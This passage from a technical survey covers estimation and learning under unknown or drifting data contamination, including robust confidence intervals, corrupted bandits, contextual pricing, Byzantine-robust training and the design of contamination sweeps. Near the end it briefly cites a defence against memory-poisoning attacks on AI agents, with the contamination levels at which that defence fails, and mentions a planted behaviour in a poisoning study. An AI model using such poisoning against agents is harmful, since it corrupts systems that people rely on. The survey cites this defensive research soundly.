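Luo and Gao's interval uses the tails of the data. In a clean normal sample, about 4.6% of the points lie more than 1.69 standard deviations below the mean, so adding 2 standard deviations to the sample's 4.6% quantile gives a value about 0.31 standard deviations above the true mean. Bad points can lower this value without limit, but they can't raise it much, because at least 95% of the data is clean and some of those clean points fall in the left tail. Subtracting a safety margin of 1 standard deviation therefore gives a valid lower bound for the mean.

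The general version replaces 2 with any t ≥ 1.6. For a lower bound, it takes the value with a share 2(1 − Φ(t)) of the sample below it, adds t and subtracts 2/t. The right tail gives an upper bound in the same way. A larger t makes the margin 2/t smaller but relies on a thinner tail, which fewer bad points can spoil. A spoiled lower bound is only too low, so it is still valid. The interval runs from the highest lower bound to the lowest upper bound, and computing it doesn't require ε.

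The interval's length is at most 4/t, where t is the largest value beyond which the tail holds more points than the contamination does, with an allowance for chance. With unlimited data, this bound is 1.7 at 1% contamination, 1.1 at 0.01% and 0.84 at one bad point in a million, so the interval shrinks only slowly as contamination falls.

Luo and Gao chose the margins to make the proof work. On 10,000 clean points the formula gives an interval of about ±0.62, seven times as wide as the one from assuming 5% contamination and using the median. For contamination up to 49% they use a margin of 8/t and start at t = 4, so the formula needs almost two billion points to apply at all. The interval's length is of the best possible order, but at ordinary sample sizes anyone with a credible cap on contamination is better off using it.

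### Tails, noise levels and deleted points

The Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and heavier tails, is a harder case than the normal. Shifting it by r changes its density by at most a factor of e^r at any point. Clean Laplace data centred on 0 therefore has the same distribution as a mixture of 95% Laplace data centred on 0.05 and 5% of something else. Even with unlimited clean data, a user who can't rule out 5% contamination can't rule out a centre of 0.05.

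The table gives Luo and Gao's orders for several shapes when the cap is a small constant. Constant factors differ between rows, so the useful comparison is how fast each row's value shrinks.

| Shape of the clean data | Order of the best length | 10,000 clean points | 100 million clean points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace or Student's t | constant | doesn't shrink | doesn't shrink |
| Normal | 1/√(log n) + 1/√(log(1/ε)) | 0.33 | 0.23 |
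| Smooth bump with fixed limits | (1/log n + 1/log(1/ε))² | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Average of three uniform variables | (1/n + ε)^(1/3) | 0.046 | 0.002 |
| Any of these, with ε known | 1/√n + ε | 0.010 | 0.0001 |

Lighter tails help because a small shift then produces a large relative surplus of points at the edge of the data. To benefit, the user has to know the tails of the clean data very well, but the tails are the part of a contaminated sample that a user can trust least. Student's t distribution approaches the normal as its degrees of freedom ν grow, but the best interval still has length at least of order 1/√ν.

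Not knowing the noise level also stops the interval from shrinking, even for normal data. A clean sample from N(0,1) has the same distribution as a mixture of 95% normal data with mean 0.04 and standard deviation 0.99, and 5% data from another distribution. So a 1% uncertainty in the noise level is enough to hide a shift of 0.04 in the mean at any sample size. But a user who knows the contamination level ε to within a factor of two doesn't need to know the noise level in advance.

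The same happens if an adversary can delete points as well as add them. Replacing 5% of a sample from N(0.125, 1) can turn it into a sample from N(0, 1), with no excess points in the tail. When the tails are heavy, the noise level is unknown, or points can be deleted, assuming that contamination is at its cap works as well as any other method, up to a constant factor.

### Many measurements per point

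Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions*, extend the theorem to data with d measurements per point. The interval becomes a region in d dimensions, and its size is its diameter, the largest distance between two points in it. If ε is unknown but at most 5%, the best diameter is of order

1/√(log(n/d)) + 1/√(log(1/ε))

With a million clean points and 1,000 measurements each, this is 0.38, compared with 0.03 for a user who knows the data is clean.

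To reach this diameter, they apply the one-dimensional bound in every direction and keep the points that satisfy all the bounds, which takes time exponential in d. They also give evidence that no practical method can do as well. The evidence is for statistical query algorithms, which access the data only through averages, each accurate to some tolerance. Many gradient-based methods work this way.

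To reach a diameter of order 1/√m, such an algorithm needs either exponentially many queries or averages so precise that estimating them takes on the order of d^(cm) points, for some constant c. Halving the diameter therefore quadruples the exponent. With d = 100 measurements per point, and ignoring constants, going from a diameter of 0.5 to 0.25 raises the number of points needed from 10⁸ to 10³². A method that uses details of individual points could in principle avoid this barrier, so the result doesn't prove the task infeasible.

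Diakonikolas and colleagues also give an algorithm that matches the barrier. It starts from an ordinary robust estimate of the mean, which a fast algorithm can find without knowing ε. It then looks for the smallest share of the data to discard so that the rest matches a normal distribution centred on that estimate in its averages, variances and higher moments up to some degree. A smaller share gives a smaller region. The algorithm doesn't require the rest to be exactly normal because, if the estimate were even slightly off, it would have to discard all the data, even if the data were clean. With the published constants, a radius of one standard deviation takes more than d⁴⁸⁰ points, so the algorithm only shows what is possible in theory.

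### When the cost shrinks or disappears

Stronger assumptions about the bad data can remove the cost. In *Confidence Intervals for Linear Models with Arbitrary Noise Contamination*, the data follows a straight-line relationship, yᵢ = βxᵢ + zᵢ, and contamination affects only the noise zᵢ, which is independent of the input xᵢ. With one input, a valid interval for the slope consists of every β for which

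|(1/n) Σ sign(xᵢβ − yᵢ)·xᵢ| ≤ C/√n

At the true slope, the sign of each residual depends only on the noise, so inputs that are symmetric around zero cancel out, apart from chance, whatever the noise looks like. The chance fluctuation has a bound that doesn't depend on ε, so the user can set C without knowing the contamination level. The interval's length is of order 1/√(n(1 − ε)²), which is the best possible order even when ε is known. At 50% contamination, the interval is about as long as it would be with a quarter as many points, all clean.

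The full method handles several inputs and needs the number of points to be large compared with the square of the number of inputs. The user doesn't have to specify the contamination level. In simulations with 20 inputs, 200 or 1,000 points and up to 80% contamination, its intervals contained the true value more than 95% of the time in every setting. A standard resampling method gave intervals of similar quality, but their coverage fell below 95% in some settings and they took 25 to 180 times as long to compute. On a classic dataset of Boston house prices, ordinary regression found 8 of 11 inputs statistically significant at the 5% level and the robust method found 6. After the team added gross errors to about 10% of the prices, the robust method found 4, a drop one would hope to see with worse data.

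This only works if the errors don't depend on the inputs. It would fail, for example, if labellers made most of their mistakes on blurry pictures. If bad points can have bad inputs too, clean data with a slope of 0 can have the same distribution as data with a slope of 0.01 and one-third contamination. If only the responses are bad but the errors depend on the inputs, a slope of 0 can look like a slope of 0.07 with 40% contamination. These differences in slope are small, but no amount of data removes the ambiguity.

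Under a milder assumption about the contamination, not knowing its level does less harm, but still some. *Adaptive Confidence Intervals in Efron's Gaussian Two-Groups Model* (Wang, Chai and Gao, 2026) assumes that some of the measured objects may be the wrong ones, but that the same instrument measures all of them. In a gene-sequencing experiment, for example, a few cells of another type may get into the sample, but the machine reads every cell equally well. The bad readings then carry the same random noise as the good ones, which rules out contamination with a sharp cutoff like the one above. For each candidate mean, the method removes a clean group with that mean and checks whether the remainder could still consist of real quantities measured with that noise.

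On clean data, the best interval length is of order n^(−1/4), or 0.1 at 10,000 points, and halving it takes 16 times as much data. If the noise level is also unknown, the length can't be shorter than order n^(−1/8), or about 0.32 at 10,000 points, and halving that takes 256 times as much. The laboratory has to commit to the shared-noise assumption in advance. Wang and colleagues show that no interval valid for all of Huber's contamination can also reach the shorter length when the noise happens to be shared. *Adaptive confidence intervals with missing data* (2026) gives an interval that depends on neither the contamination level nor the noise level, but for a different setting, a simplified model of missing data.

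For yes-or-no data, the precision lost by not knowing the contamination level depends on the proportion of "yes" records. *Robust Confidence Intervals for a Binomial Proportion* (Cho, Luo and Gao, 2025) gives the example of a long list of records, 10% of which are "yes". The true rate may be 10% with no errors, or 0% with one record in ten wrong. A valid interval has to include both rates, so it is at least 0.1 long at any sample size. If every record is "no" and contamination is below 50%, however, the true rate must be close to zero, because a substantial rate would have produced some "yes" records among the clean majority. With 10,000 such records, the interval runs from 0 to 0.0015.

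When each record counts successes in m trials instead of one, its distribution gets closer to normal as m grows, and the interval can shrink with more records and less contamination until its length is of order 1/m. Cho and colleagues also study a random network in which every pair of nodes has the same chance of a link, except that some nodes are corrupted and can have arbitrary links. There the interval can't shrink as contamination falls, because a shorter one could be used to detect hidden communities that earlier work proved undetectable. In both the yes-or-no data and the network, the best point estimate has the same order of error whether or not the user knows ε.

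### What an operator can still say

A predictor can degrade gracefully while its operator cannot tell how far it has degraded. Suppose a firm publishes the median of its sensor readings every month. The data is clean in March, but 5% of it is bad in April, which puts the median off by up to 0.066 standard deviations. If the bad points are placed to blend in with the rest, the two months look the same. Likewise, when some test labels may be wrong, a measured error rate of 10% might consist entirely of labelling mistakes.

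The operator can still use the median's worst-case curve in Huber's model to make conditional statements. Ignoring sampling error, the median is off by at most 0.013 if 1% of the data is bad and by at most 0.43 if 25% is. If only an error above 0.43 would change the firm's decision, the firm needs to rule out 25% contamination, and 11 random checks that find no bad data do so with 95% confidence. If an error of 0.013 would matter, it needs 299 such checks to rule out 1%. The operator of a neural network usually has only measured curves, and can make such statements only about the kinds of bad data used to measure them.

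## What happens when the level changes over time

People usually refit predictors on a window of recent data rather than on one self-contained month, and the average contamination level over a whole stream is a poor estimate of the level in any one window.

Suppose records arrive in 100 batches of 100, and 500 of the 10,000 are bad, so overall contamination is 5%. If every batch contains five bad records, a model refitted after each batch on the latest ten always trains on 5% bad data. In Huber's model, the median is then off by at most 0.066 standard deviations, ignoring sampling error. The 500 bad records could also be five fully corrupt batches in a row, perhaps because a sensor got stuck. As those batches arrive, the bad share of the ten-batch window rises to 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 50%. The median's worst-case error rises to 0.14, 0.32, 0.57 and 0.97 standard deviations, and at 50% it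 has no limit. The window stays half corrupt for six consecutive refits, and fourteen refits use some bad data.

Zhang and Cutkosky (2025), in *Unconstrained Robust Online Convex Optimization*, give a similar example with a learner that updates after every observation. The learner tries to find the number 1, and in each of 400 rounds it receives a signal to move up or down. When they reversed the signal in rounds 300 to 319, again 5% of the total, the learner's answer moved away from 1 exponentially fast. Learners of this type take larger steps the longer the signals agree, so that they can reach distant targets quickly, but this also means that a run of wrong signals can move them far from the target. If the learner's answers must stay within a fixed range, each corrupted round can add only a limited loss, even if the learner makes no allowance for corruption.

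### Counting total corruption instead of a rate

For learning over time, theorists often replace the contamination rate ε with the total contamination over all rounds. The usual setting is the bandit problem. In each of T rounds, a website shows one of K ads and observes whether the visitor clicks. It learns nothing about the other ads. Each ad has a fixed, unknown click rate. An ad's gap, Δ, is the difference between its click rate and the best ad's.

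An adversary may alter the clicks. The corruption in a round is the largest change the adversary makes to any ad's result, a number between 0 and 1, and the corruption budget C is the sum over all rounds. If each record in the stream above is one round, C is at most 500 whether the bad records arrive in a burst or spread out. Likewise, if ε rises from 1% to 12% over twelve months of 10,000 rounds each, C is at most 7,800, the same as at a steady 6.5%. A guarantee in terms of C therefore holds for any timing of the corruption.

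Regret is the number of clicks the site loses compared with showing the best ad every time. One can count either the observed clicks or the clicks the site would have received without tampering, and the two counts differ by at most C.

### Why a few early corruptions are enough

*Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) introduced this model with click fraud as a main example. Bots can repeatedly trigger a competitor's ad without clicking it, which makes the ad look unpopular.

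Active arm elimination, a standard method, is very vulnerable to this. It shows the ads in turn and keeps an interval of about ±√(log T/n) around each ad's observed click rate, where n is the number of times it has shown the ad. It permanently drops an ad once that ad's whole interval lies below another's. With a million rounds and two ads, A with a click rate of 50% and B with 30%, the method drops B on clean data after showing it about 1,400 times, losing about 280 clicks.

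Now suppose an adversary erases every click on A from the start. After about 614 showings, A's interval lies below B's and the method drops A. The adversary has erased only about 307 clicks, 0.03% of the number of rounds, but the site loses about 200,000 clicks by showing B in all the remaining rounds. Later clean data can't repair this, because the method never shows A again.

This trick doesn't work against methods built for fully adversarial rewards, such as EXP3. But their regret is of order √(KT) even on clean data, about 1,400 clicks here, because they can't exploit mostly stable click rates.

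If the site knows an upper bound on C, it can widen each interval by C/n. With a bound of 307 in the example, the method keeps the better ad, but it shows B about 5,900 times before dropping it, so it loses almost 1,200 clicks even if nobody tampers. This is the same dilemma as with the assumed level β.

### A race between fast and tolerant layers

Lykouris and colleagues avoid the dilemma with random sampling. Suppose first that the total corruption C is known. The site runs two copies of the elimination method, and in each round it picks the slow copy with probability 1/C and the fast copy otherwise. The slow copy is picked so rarely that it encounters only one unit of corruption on average, which slightly wider intervals can absorb. When the slow copy drops an ad, the fast copy must drop it too. The fast copy finds the best ad quickly if the data is clean, and the slow copy eventually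 corrects the fast copy's mistake if it isn't.

When C is unknown, the site runs about log₂ T copies, called layers, which is 20 for a million rounds:

1. In each round, the site picks layer 1 with probability about ½, layer 2 with probability ¼, layer 3 with probability ⅛, and so on.
2. The chosen layer shows whichever of its remaining ads it has shown least often, and records the result.
3. When a layer drops an ad, all faster layers drop it as well.
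4. If the chosen layer has no ads left, the site shows an ad from the fastest layer that still has some.

Whatever C turns out to be, some layer is slow enough to tolerate it. With C = 300, layer 9 takes part in one round in 512 and meets about 0.6 units of corruption on average. Until it has seen enough data to drop the bad ads, the faster layers may be showing the wrong ones, and this waiting time causes most of the regret. The regret is at most of order

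Σ (K·C + log T)·log(KT)/Δ

where the sum runs over all ads except the best. It grows in a straight line with C, and the site never has to specify C.

The method works only if the adversary commits to its changes before the site draws the ad. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) studies an adversary who sees the choice first. This adversary can save its budget for rounds in which a rarely shown option comes up, because each unit of corruption does more damage the rarer the option is. The paper gives an algorithm that withstands this, but the algorithm has to know C.

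### Why the growth is unavoidable

Lykouris and colleagues prove that no algorithm that is close to optimal on clean data can also keep its regret small for every value of C.

An algorithm whose regret with two ads is at most of order log(T)/Δ on clean data can show the worse ad only about log(T)/Δ² times on that data, because each showing adds Δ to the regret. If we divide the rounds into stretches, each several times as long as all the earlier ones combined, there are on the order of log T stretches. In at least one of them, the algorithm therefore shows the worse ad only about 1/Δ² times, a number that doesn't grow with T.

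The adversary looks for a stretch of rounds in which the algorithm rarely tries the ad that looks worse, then creates a situation in which that ad is really the better one. It corrupts every round before the stretch so that the history looks the same as in the original situation. During the stretch, the algorithm tries the better ad too few times to reliably notice that it is better, and loses Δ in almost every round. The stretch is at least as long as the corrupted period, so regret is at least proportional to C. The proof also works when the algorithm knows that C is either zero or one particular value, so this growth results from learning quickly on clean data rather than from ignorance of C's possible values.

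The theorem does not apply to EXP3 because EXP3 learns more slowly on clean data. Its √(KT) bound holds for any C as long as altered clicks count as real ones. If only genuine clicks count, the theorem applies to every algorithm. Suppose every visitor clicks on one ad and nobody clicks on the other, and an adversary makes the two ads look identical for the first C rounds. Any algorithm has to guess during those rounds, so it loses C/2 clicks on average.

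### Adding the corruption instead of multiplying it

In the bound of Lykouris and colleagues, the factor log(KT)/Δ multiplies C. Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, remove that factor with an algorithm called BARBAR, whose regret is at most of order

K·C + Σ log²(KT)/Δ

BARBAR works in epochs, each about four times as long as the last. It estimates every ad's gap from the previous epoch's data alone, then shows each ad a number of times inversely proportional to the square of its estimated gap. It never stops showing any ad entirely, so an ad that bots have made look bad gets another chance in the next epoch. In the proof, the influence of old corruption shrinks eightfold with each further epoch.

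The table gives both bounds, without constants, for the example with two ads, a gap of 0.2 and a million rounds. Showing the worse ad every time would lose 200,000 clicks.

| Corruption budget C | Bound of Lykouris and colleagues | Bound of Gupta and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,050 |
| 10 | 2,450 | 1,070 |
| 100 | 15,500 | 1,250 |
| 1,000 | 146,000 | 3,050 |

BARBAR's constants are large, though. With the published settings and a 1% chance of failure, it would show the two ads equally often for about the first 446,000 rounds, even on clean data.

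Dividing the second bound by T gives the loss per round, which is about K times the average contamination level plus a term that vanishes as T grows. Performance therefore degrades gracefully with the average level, regardless of when the contamination occurs. Gupta and colleagues write that BARBAR tolerates some corruption with virtually no loss. On the hardest problems, where the gaps are tiny, that amount is of order √(T/K), or about 700 of a million rounds. This is only 0.07% of the rounds, and the share falls as T grows, so the tolerance doesn't help against a steady 5% contamination level.

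Bounds with C as an additive term have since become the standard benchmark, according to *Robust and Computationally Efficient Linear Contextual Bandits under Adversarial Corruption* (2026). The factor K has also disappeared. *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Parallelizable Framework for Stochastic Bandits* (2025) credits Zimmert and Seldin (2021) with a bound of order C + Σ log(T)/Δ. The best bound for a known C has the same form, so not knowing C now makes almost no difference to the bound in this problem.

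### The price of an unknown budget in pricing

In pricing, the loss from not knowing C can be measured. *Decoupling Corruption and Horizon in Robust Contextual Pricing* (Castiglioni and Stradi, 2026) studies a seller who meets one buyer per round. The buyer's valuation is a weighted sum of d known features, such as the product's size and age, but the seller doesn't know the weights. The seller posts a price and observes only whether the buyer accepts it, and in up to C rounds that observation may be false. Regret is the revenue lost compared with charging every buyer exactly their valuation.

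A seller who knows C can achieve regret of order

Cd + d² log T

and a seller who doesn't know C can achieve, with high probability, order

Cd + d² log T + d log² T

The table shows what this means for a million rounds and C = 100, leaving out constants.

| Features d | Regret with C known | Extra regret with C unknown | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 114 | 191 | 168% |
| 5 | 845 | 954 | 113% |
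| 20 | 7,526 | 3,817 | 51% |

The extra term doesn't depend on C, so its relative weight falls as corruption grows. With five features and C = 1,000, the increase is only 18%.

The extra loss comes from checking predictions. A seller who knows C can keep many separate sets of evidence, more than twice as many as false observations could spoil. Each set gives a range for the buyer's valuation, and the seller ignores the most extreme ranges to get a safe, nearly optimal price. A seller who doesn't know C can't tell how many sets are enough. The algorithm of Castiglioni and Stradi therefore keeps a single set and occasionally posts a price slightly above its prediction. If the buyer accepts, the prediction was too low, so the algorithm discards the evidence and starts again. If the prediction was right, the check usually loses a sale.

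The algorithm checks less often as similar checks succeed, and slightly more often again after one fails. Without that increase, an adversary with a budget of only about log² T could keep the price too low for the entire run. If the algorithm instead returned to its full checking rate after each failure, the regret would grow to order C log T.

Castiglioni and Stradi also prove that nobody can avoid the log² T term if the guarantee must hold with probability 1 − 1/T, even with one feature and a constant valuation. The proof compares two situations:

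1. The valuation is ½ and all observations are true. Every price above ½ loses a sale and costs ½. If regret grew more slowly than log² T, so would the number of these high prices. Among about log T separate time intervals, at least one would then contain fewer than order log T of them.
2. The valuation is 1. Prices up to ½ succeed in both situations, so only the high prices can reveal the difference. The adversary falsifies every observation before the chosen interval, and an equal number of randomly chosen ones inside it. If these happen to include every round with a high price, the seller sees exactly what it would have seen in the first situation and goes on charging at most ½.

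Suppose the interval is ten times as long as the period before it. Each high price then has about a one in ten chance of falling in a falsified round, and five high prices all do so with a chance of about one in 100,000. This is more than the one in a million failure rate allowed by a guarantee that holds with probability 1 − 1/T over a million rounds. If all five fall in falsified rounds, the seller loses at least ½ in each round of the interval, for a total of at least 2.5 times C. The adversary can make this multiple as large as it likes by lengthening the interval. The theorem doesn't rule out a smaller penalty when regret only has to be low on average.

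An extra log² T is a mild penalty compared with the one an unknown level imposes on confidence intervals. The algorithm is impractical because its computing time per round grows in proportion to T^d. It also assumes that the adversary decides whether to attack before the seller draws a price.

### Faulty machines that switch identity

In distributed training, many machines each compute a gradient from some of the data, and a server combines the gradients to update the model. A machine with a fault or poisoned data, called a Byzantine machine, may send anything. Combining the gradients with a robust rule, such as the median of each coordinate, isn't enough to protect the model. Honest gradients vary around the true one, and faulty machines can send gradients with a small, consistent error that falls within that variation.

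The usual remedy is momentum, in which each machine sends a running average of its gradients over many rounds. Averaging reduces the variation among honest machines' gradients, which makes faulty ones easier to detect. But it relies on the same machines staying faulty. If a faulty machine recovers, its average still contains old errors, and if the fault moves around, it can contaminate every machine's average. *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (Dorfman, Yehya and Levy, 2024) describes an attack on momentum that needs the set of faulty machines to change in only about √T of T rounds.

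DynaBRO averages gradients within a single round. In half of the rounds each machine computes 2 gradients, in a quarter of them 4, in an eighth of them 8, and so on. The server makes one robust estimate from all of the round's gradients and another from half of them. It multiplies the difference by the number of gradients per machine and adds this correction to an estimate from one gradient per machine. Because the rare long rounds get a large weight, the result is on average about as accurate as if every machine had computed T gradients in every round, while the average number each machine computes per round grows only with log T. A machine that turns faulty in the middle of a long round could spoil the estimate, so the server drops the correction whenever the two robust estimates differ by more than random variation in the honest machines' gradients would explain.

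Changing the set of faulty machines between rounds doesn't harm this method. If the set changes within rounds, the method still converges as fast as it would with a fixed set, provided this happens in no more than about √T of the T rounds, or 100 out of 10,000. Beyond that, the error grows linearly with the number of such rounds. One version doesn't need the share of faulty machines as an input, but it needs a bound on how much the honest machines' reports vary, and it tolerates fewer changes.

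Dorfman and colleagues tested DynaBRO on handwritten digits with 17 machines, 8 of them faulty, choosing a new faulty group every 5, 10, 20 or 100 rounds. Its accuracy was stable throughout. Momentum that averages about 100 rounds failed when the group changed every 100 rounds, but momentum that averages about 10 rounds still worked when the group changed every 20 rounds.

The proofs for DynaBRO assume that the share of faulty machines stays constant and below one half. One experiment, on CIFAR-10 images, let that share vary. Each of 25 machines could turn faulty at random for 10 or 50 rounds, with at most 72% faulty at once. Short momentum did slightly better than DynaBRO when few machines were faulty at a time, but DynaBRO was clearly better in the two harder settings, where the faulty share sometimes exceeded one half. These experiments left out the rule for dropping suspicious corrections,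 so they don't test the exact method the proofs cover.

### Corruption rates that differ between records

When the level varies and someone knows roughly how, the problem becomes much easier. Chaudhuri, Li and Courtade (2025), in *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates*, give every record its own probability λᵢ of being corrupt. For data within a bounded range, they show that it is enough to pick a threshold t, average the records whose λᵢ is at most t, and ignore the rest. The best achievable squared error is of order

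min over t of 1/N(t) + t²

where N(t) is the number of records with a rate of at most t. A higher threshold admits more data, which reduces random error, but also more corruption.

For example, a firm might have 100 records checked by an expert, 10,000 from a contractor and 100,000 from the web, with corruption rates of 0.1%, 2% and 20%. The error, measured as the square root of the squared error and ignoring constants, is about 0.1 with the expert's records alone, 0.022 with the contractor's added, and 0.2 with all three. The firm should discard the web data, which is 91% of its records, and collecting more of it wouldn't help. Chaudhuri and colleagues prove a matching result for one column of normal data. For data with d measurements per record, their bounds on the squared error are within a factor of √d of each other.

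The user needs only upper bounds on the rates that are right to within a constant factor. In the burst example, someone who knew which five batches were corrupt could drop them and lose only 5% of the data. The damage there comes from not knowing when the corruption happened. One way to find out is to compare each batch with trusted data, as Konstantinov and Lampert do with each source.

Dropping the bad records is not always enough, however. Yang and Sandberg (2026), in *Subsample-Based Estimation under Dynamic Contamination*, examine models that forecast each value from earlier ones. Suppose a model forecasts each day's value as 0.8 times the previous day's, all true values are near 0, and a fault records a 10 on day 50. The forecast error is about 10 on day 50 and about −8 on day 51, when the forecast is 8 and the true value is near 0. Deleting day 50's error leaves day 51's in the fit.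 Even someone who knows exactly which records are bad gets the wrong estimate unless they also remove the later forecast errors those records cause. In a model that uses the last p values, each bad record affects the forecasts for the next p days. In models that also use past forecast errors, the effect fades but never quite ends.

### Telling a real change from contamination

So far only the contamination has changed over time, but the true values behind click rates and sensor readings also change. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Online change point detection under heavy-tailedness and contamination*, let the contamination level differ at every step, as long as it never exceeds a known ceiling ε. After n readings, the mean of the clean data jumps once, by h standard deviations. A detector should raise the alarm soon after the jump and rarely before it. Their detector compares a robust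 average of the first readings with one of the latest readings, for many window lengths, and uses medians for the shortest windows.

When the data have tails like the normal distribution's and the chance of a false alarm is α, the delay depends on the size of the jump. The example column uses n = 10,000, α = 1% and ε = 5%, and leaves out constants.

| Size of the jump h | Order of the delay, in readings | Example |
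|---|---|---|
| Below about ε√(log(1/ε)), or below 1/√n | No method can detect it reliably | Any jump below 0.09 |
| From there up to √(log(1/ε)) | log(n/α)/h² | 221 readings for h = 0.25 and 55 for h = 0.5 |
| Above √(log(1/ε)) | log(n/α)/log(1/ε) | 5 readings for any jump above 1.7 |

Contamination can imitate or hide a small jump, so the smallest jumps are undetectable however long one waits. In the last row, the delay doesn't shrink even if the mean jumps by a thousand standard deviations, because a single extreme reading is probably an outlier. At 5% contamination, the chance of four outliers in a row is about one in 160,000, which still produces too many false alarms over 10,000 readings, but five in a row are rare enough to signal a jump.

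The detector needs ε and the shape of the tails as inputs, and the proofs cover only contamination ceilings below 9%. It would fail on the burst, because the contamination in five fully corrupt batches is far above any such ceiling, and 500 bad readings in a row look exactly like a real change that later reverses.

### Short and long training windows

The firm has to balance these dangers when it chooses a training window. A long window dilutes a burst but responds slowly when the true value changes. Suppose the true centre rises steadily by 0.01 standard deviations per batch, and the firm uses the median of the latest batches. The data in a window of w batches is on average (w − 1)/2 batches old, so the estimate lags by 0.005(w − 1) standard deviations. The table adds this lag to the median's worst-case error when a window contains all five corrupt batches, which is a slight simplification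 of how the two combine.

| Window, in batches | Highest share of bad data | Worst error from the burst | Lag behind the truth | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | no limit | 0.05 | no limit |
| 20 | 25% | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.53 |
| 40 | 12.5% | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| 100 | 5% | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.56 |

If no burst comes, the ten-batch window is the best of the four. If one does, the 40-batch window is best, but it has an extra lag of 0.15 in quiet times. The right length depends on the longest burst the firm expects, so the firm has to make another guess in advance.

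The algorithms in this section differ in how much past data they use. Over 10,000 rounds, and leaving out constants, momentum tuned for a fixed set of faulty machines averages about 100 rounds, while older methods keep statistics over 300 rounds or the entire run. DynaBRO's average window is only about nine gradients. This works because every machine can compute extra gradients on demand, whereas a firm can't collect more reviews from a past day. BARBAR makes each window four times as long as the previous one but discards all older data, which is safe only because the click rates don't change.

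### Which results cover a drifting level

Few results let the contamination level change over time, and several papers with a time element keep it constant. In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025), an attacker adapts to everything the learner has done so far, but each data point is poisoned with the same probability. In *Exploring the Noise Robustness of Online Conformal Prediction* (2025), Xi, Liu and colleagues study classifiers that output a set of labels meant to contain the right one 90% of the time. With 15% wrong labels on ImageNet, the average set grew to 171 labels. A correction cut it to 13, but it requires a known, constant noise rate.

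Nagaraj, Gerych and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Time Series under Temporal Label Noise*, directly model how label noise changes over time. They let label quality improve, worsen or cycle, and estimate the error rate as a function of time from the data. Like other estimates of ε, theirs depends on assumptions about the errors.

| Result | What may vary over time | What the user must supply | Does the truth change? |
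|---|---|---|---|
| Lykouris and colleagues, Gupta and colleagues | Level and timing, with damage growing with the total C | Nothing about C | No |
| Castiglioni and Stradi, C unknown | Level and timing, with damage growing with C | Nothing about C | Buyers differ, but the pricing rule is fixed |
| Zhang and Cutkosky | Level and timing | A bound on the total | The loss may change, but the comparison is with one fixed answer |
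| Dorfman and colleagues | Which machines are faulty | A bound on the honest scatter | No |
| Chaudhuri and colleagues | The rate of each record | The rates, to within a constant factor | No |
| Tang and colleagues | The level at every step, below a ceiling | The ceiling and the shape of the tails | One jump |
| Nagaraj and colleagues | The label error rate | Nothing about the rate, which the method estimates | The labels form a sequence |

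When a firm retrains every month on fresh reviews, the pattern it is trying to learn changes, the contamination level drifts, and the firm has no credible upper bound on that level. None of these guarantees covers all three conditions at once, partly because when more than half of a window is corrupt, the corrupt data can look like the new true pattern. A few trusted cases from the current month would distinguish the two, whatever the contamination level was in earlier months.

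## How to test a predictor against unknown and changing contamination

No guarantee applies when a firm's contamination level is unknown and drifting while the truth also changes, so the firm has to rely on experiments. Many users of neural networks are in the same position because, as Ghosh and Jana point out, researchers have tested most robust training methods for regression networks mainly by experiment.

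The usual experiment is a sweep, in which researchers corrupt the training data at several fixed levels, retrain the predictor at each level, and score every version on clean data. *UFO* (2026), which presents a method for networks that learn a series of tasks from graph data, is typical. It gives random wrong labels to 0%, 15% or 30% of the training examples and keeps both the test set and the validation set, which is used to choose a method's settings, clean.

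### Four summaries of a sweep

Predictor A from the second section collapses above 10% contamination, and predictor B loses 0.4 points per percentage point. A sweep over five levels would give these scores:

| Contamination level | 0% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of A | 95% | 95% | 95% | 60% | 60% |
| Accuracy of B | 92% | 90% | 88% | 84% | 80% |

One can summarise each row in four ways:

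| Summary | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 95% | 92% |
| Average over the five levels | 81% | 86.8% |
| Largest fall between neighbouring levels | 35 points | 4 points |
| Level at which accuracy drops below a minimum of 85% | just above 10% | 17.5% |

A does better only on clean accuracy. The last row uses the full curves, which a real tester wouldn't have. From the five scores, the tester would know only that both predictors cross 85% accuracy between 10% and 20% contamination. A straight line between A's scores at those levels would put A's crossing at 12.9%, which is too high.

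Random variation between training runs exaggerates the largest fall. If each score has a random error of about one point, even a flat curve will show a largest fall of about 1.5 points across five levels. Testers can reduce this effect by averaging several repeats of each run.

### How the choice of levels can reverse a ranking

The average depends on which levels the tester includes. At 0%, 2%, 5%, 8% and 10%, A averages 95% and B averages 90%, but with the original five levels, B leads by almost six points. The original levels are also unevenly spaced. Three of the five lie at or below 10%, so their average overstates A's performance. Over the whole range from 0% to 30%, A averages 71.7% and B 86%.

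An equal-weight average also implies that every contamination level is equally common. In the original sweep, this means assuming that 40% of training sets have at least 20% bad data, whereas Hampel found 5–10% typical. If a firm instead expects the five levels 40%, 30%, 20%, 7% and 3% of the time, A averages 91.5% and B 89.7%, which reverses the ranking again. Testers should therefore publish the score at every level so that users can apply their own weights.

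A sweep can also stop at too low a level to show where a defence fails. *MemAudit* (2026) is a defence against attackers who plant entries in an AI agent's memory of past tasks. It stopped every attack when 10% or 15% of the entries were bad, but broke down at 24% and above, and at 50% the attacks succeeded at least 90% of the time. The highest level isn't always the worst, however. In the experiments of Clarke and colleagues, the planted behaviour was most common at an intermediate level, so the lowest score at any level is a safer summary than the score at the highest one.

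The first few contamination levels in a sweep matter too. Ozbek and colleagues tested their detectors of attacks on a water-treatment plant under twelve conditions, with three kinds of contamination at four levels each. The table shows the F1 scores of five detectors.

| Detector | Clean score | Largest loss in any condition | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder for sequences | 0.881 | 0.442 | 0.439 |
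| Local outlier factor, based on the density of neighbours | 0.876 | 0.660 | 0.216 |
| Principal component analysis | 0.813 | 0.045 | 0.768 |
| Histograms of each measurement | 0.771 | 0.007 | 0.764 |
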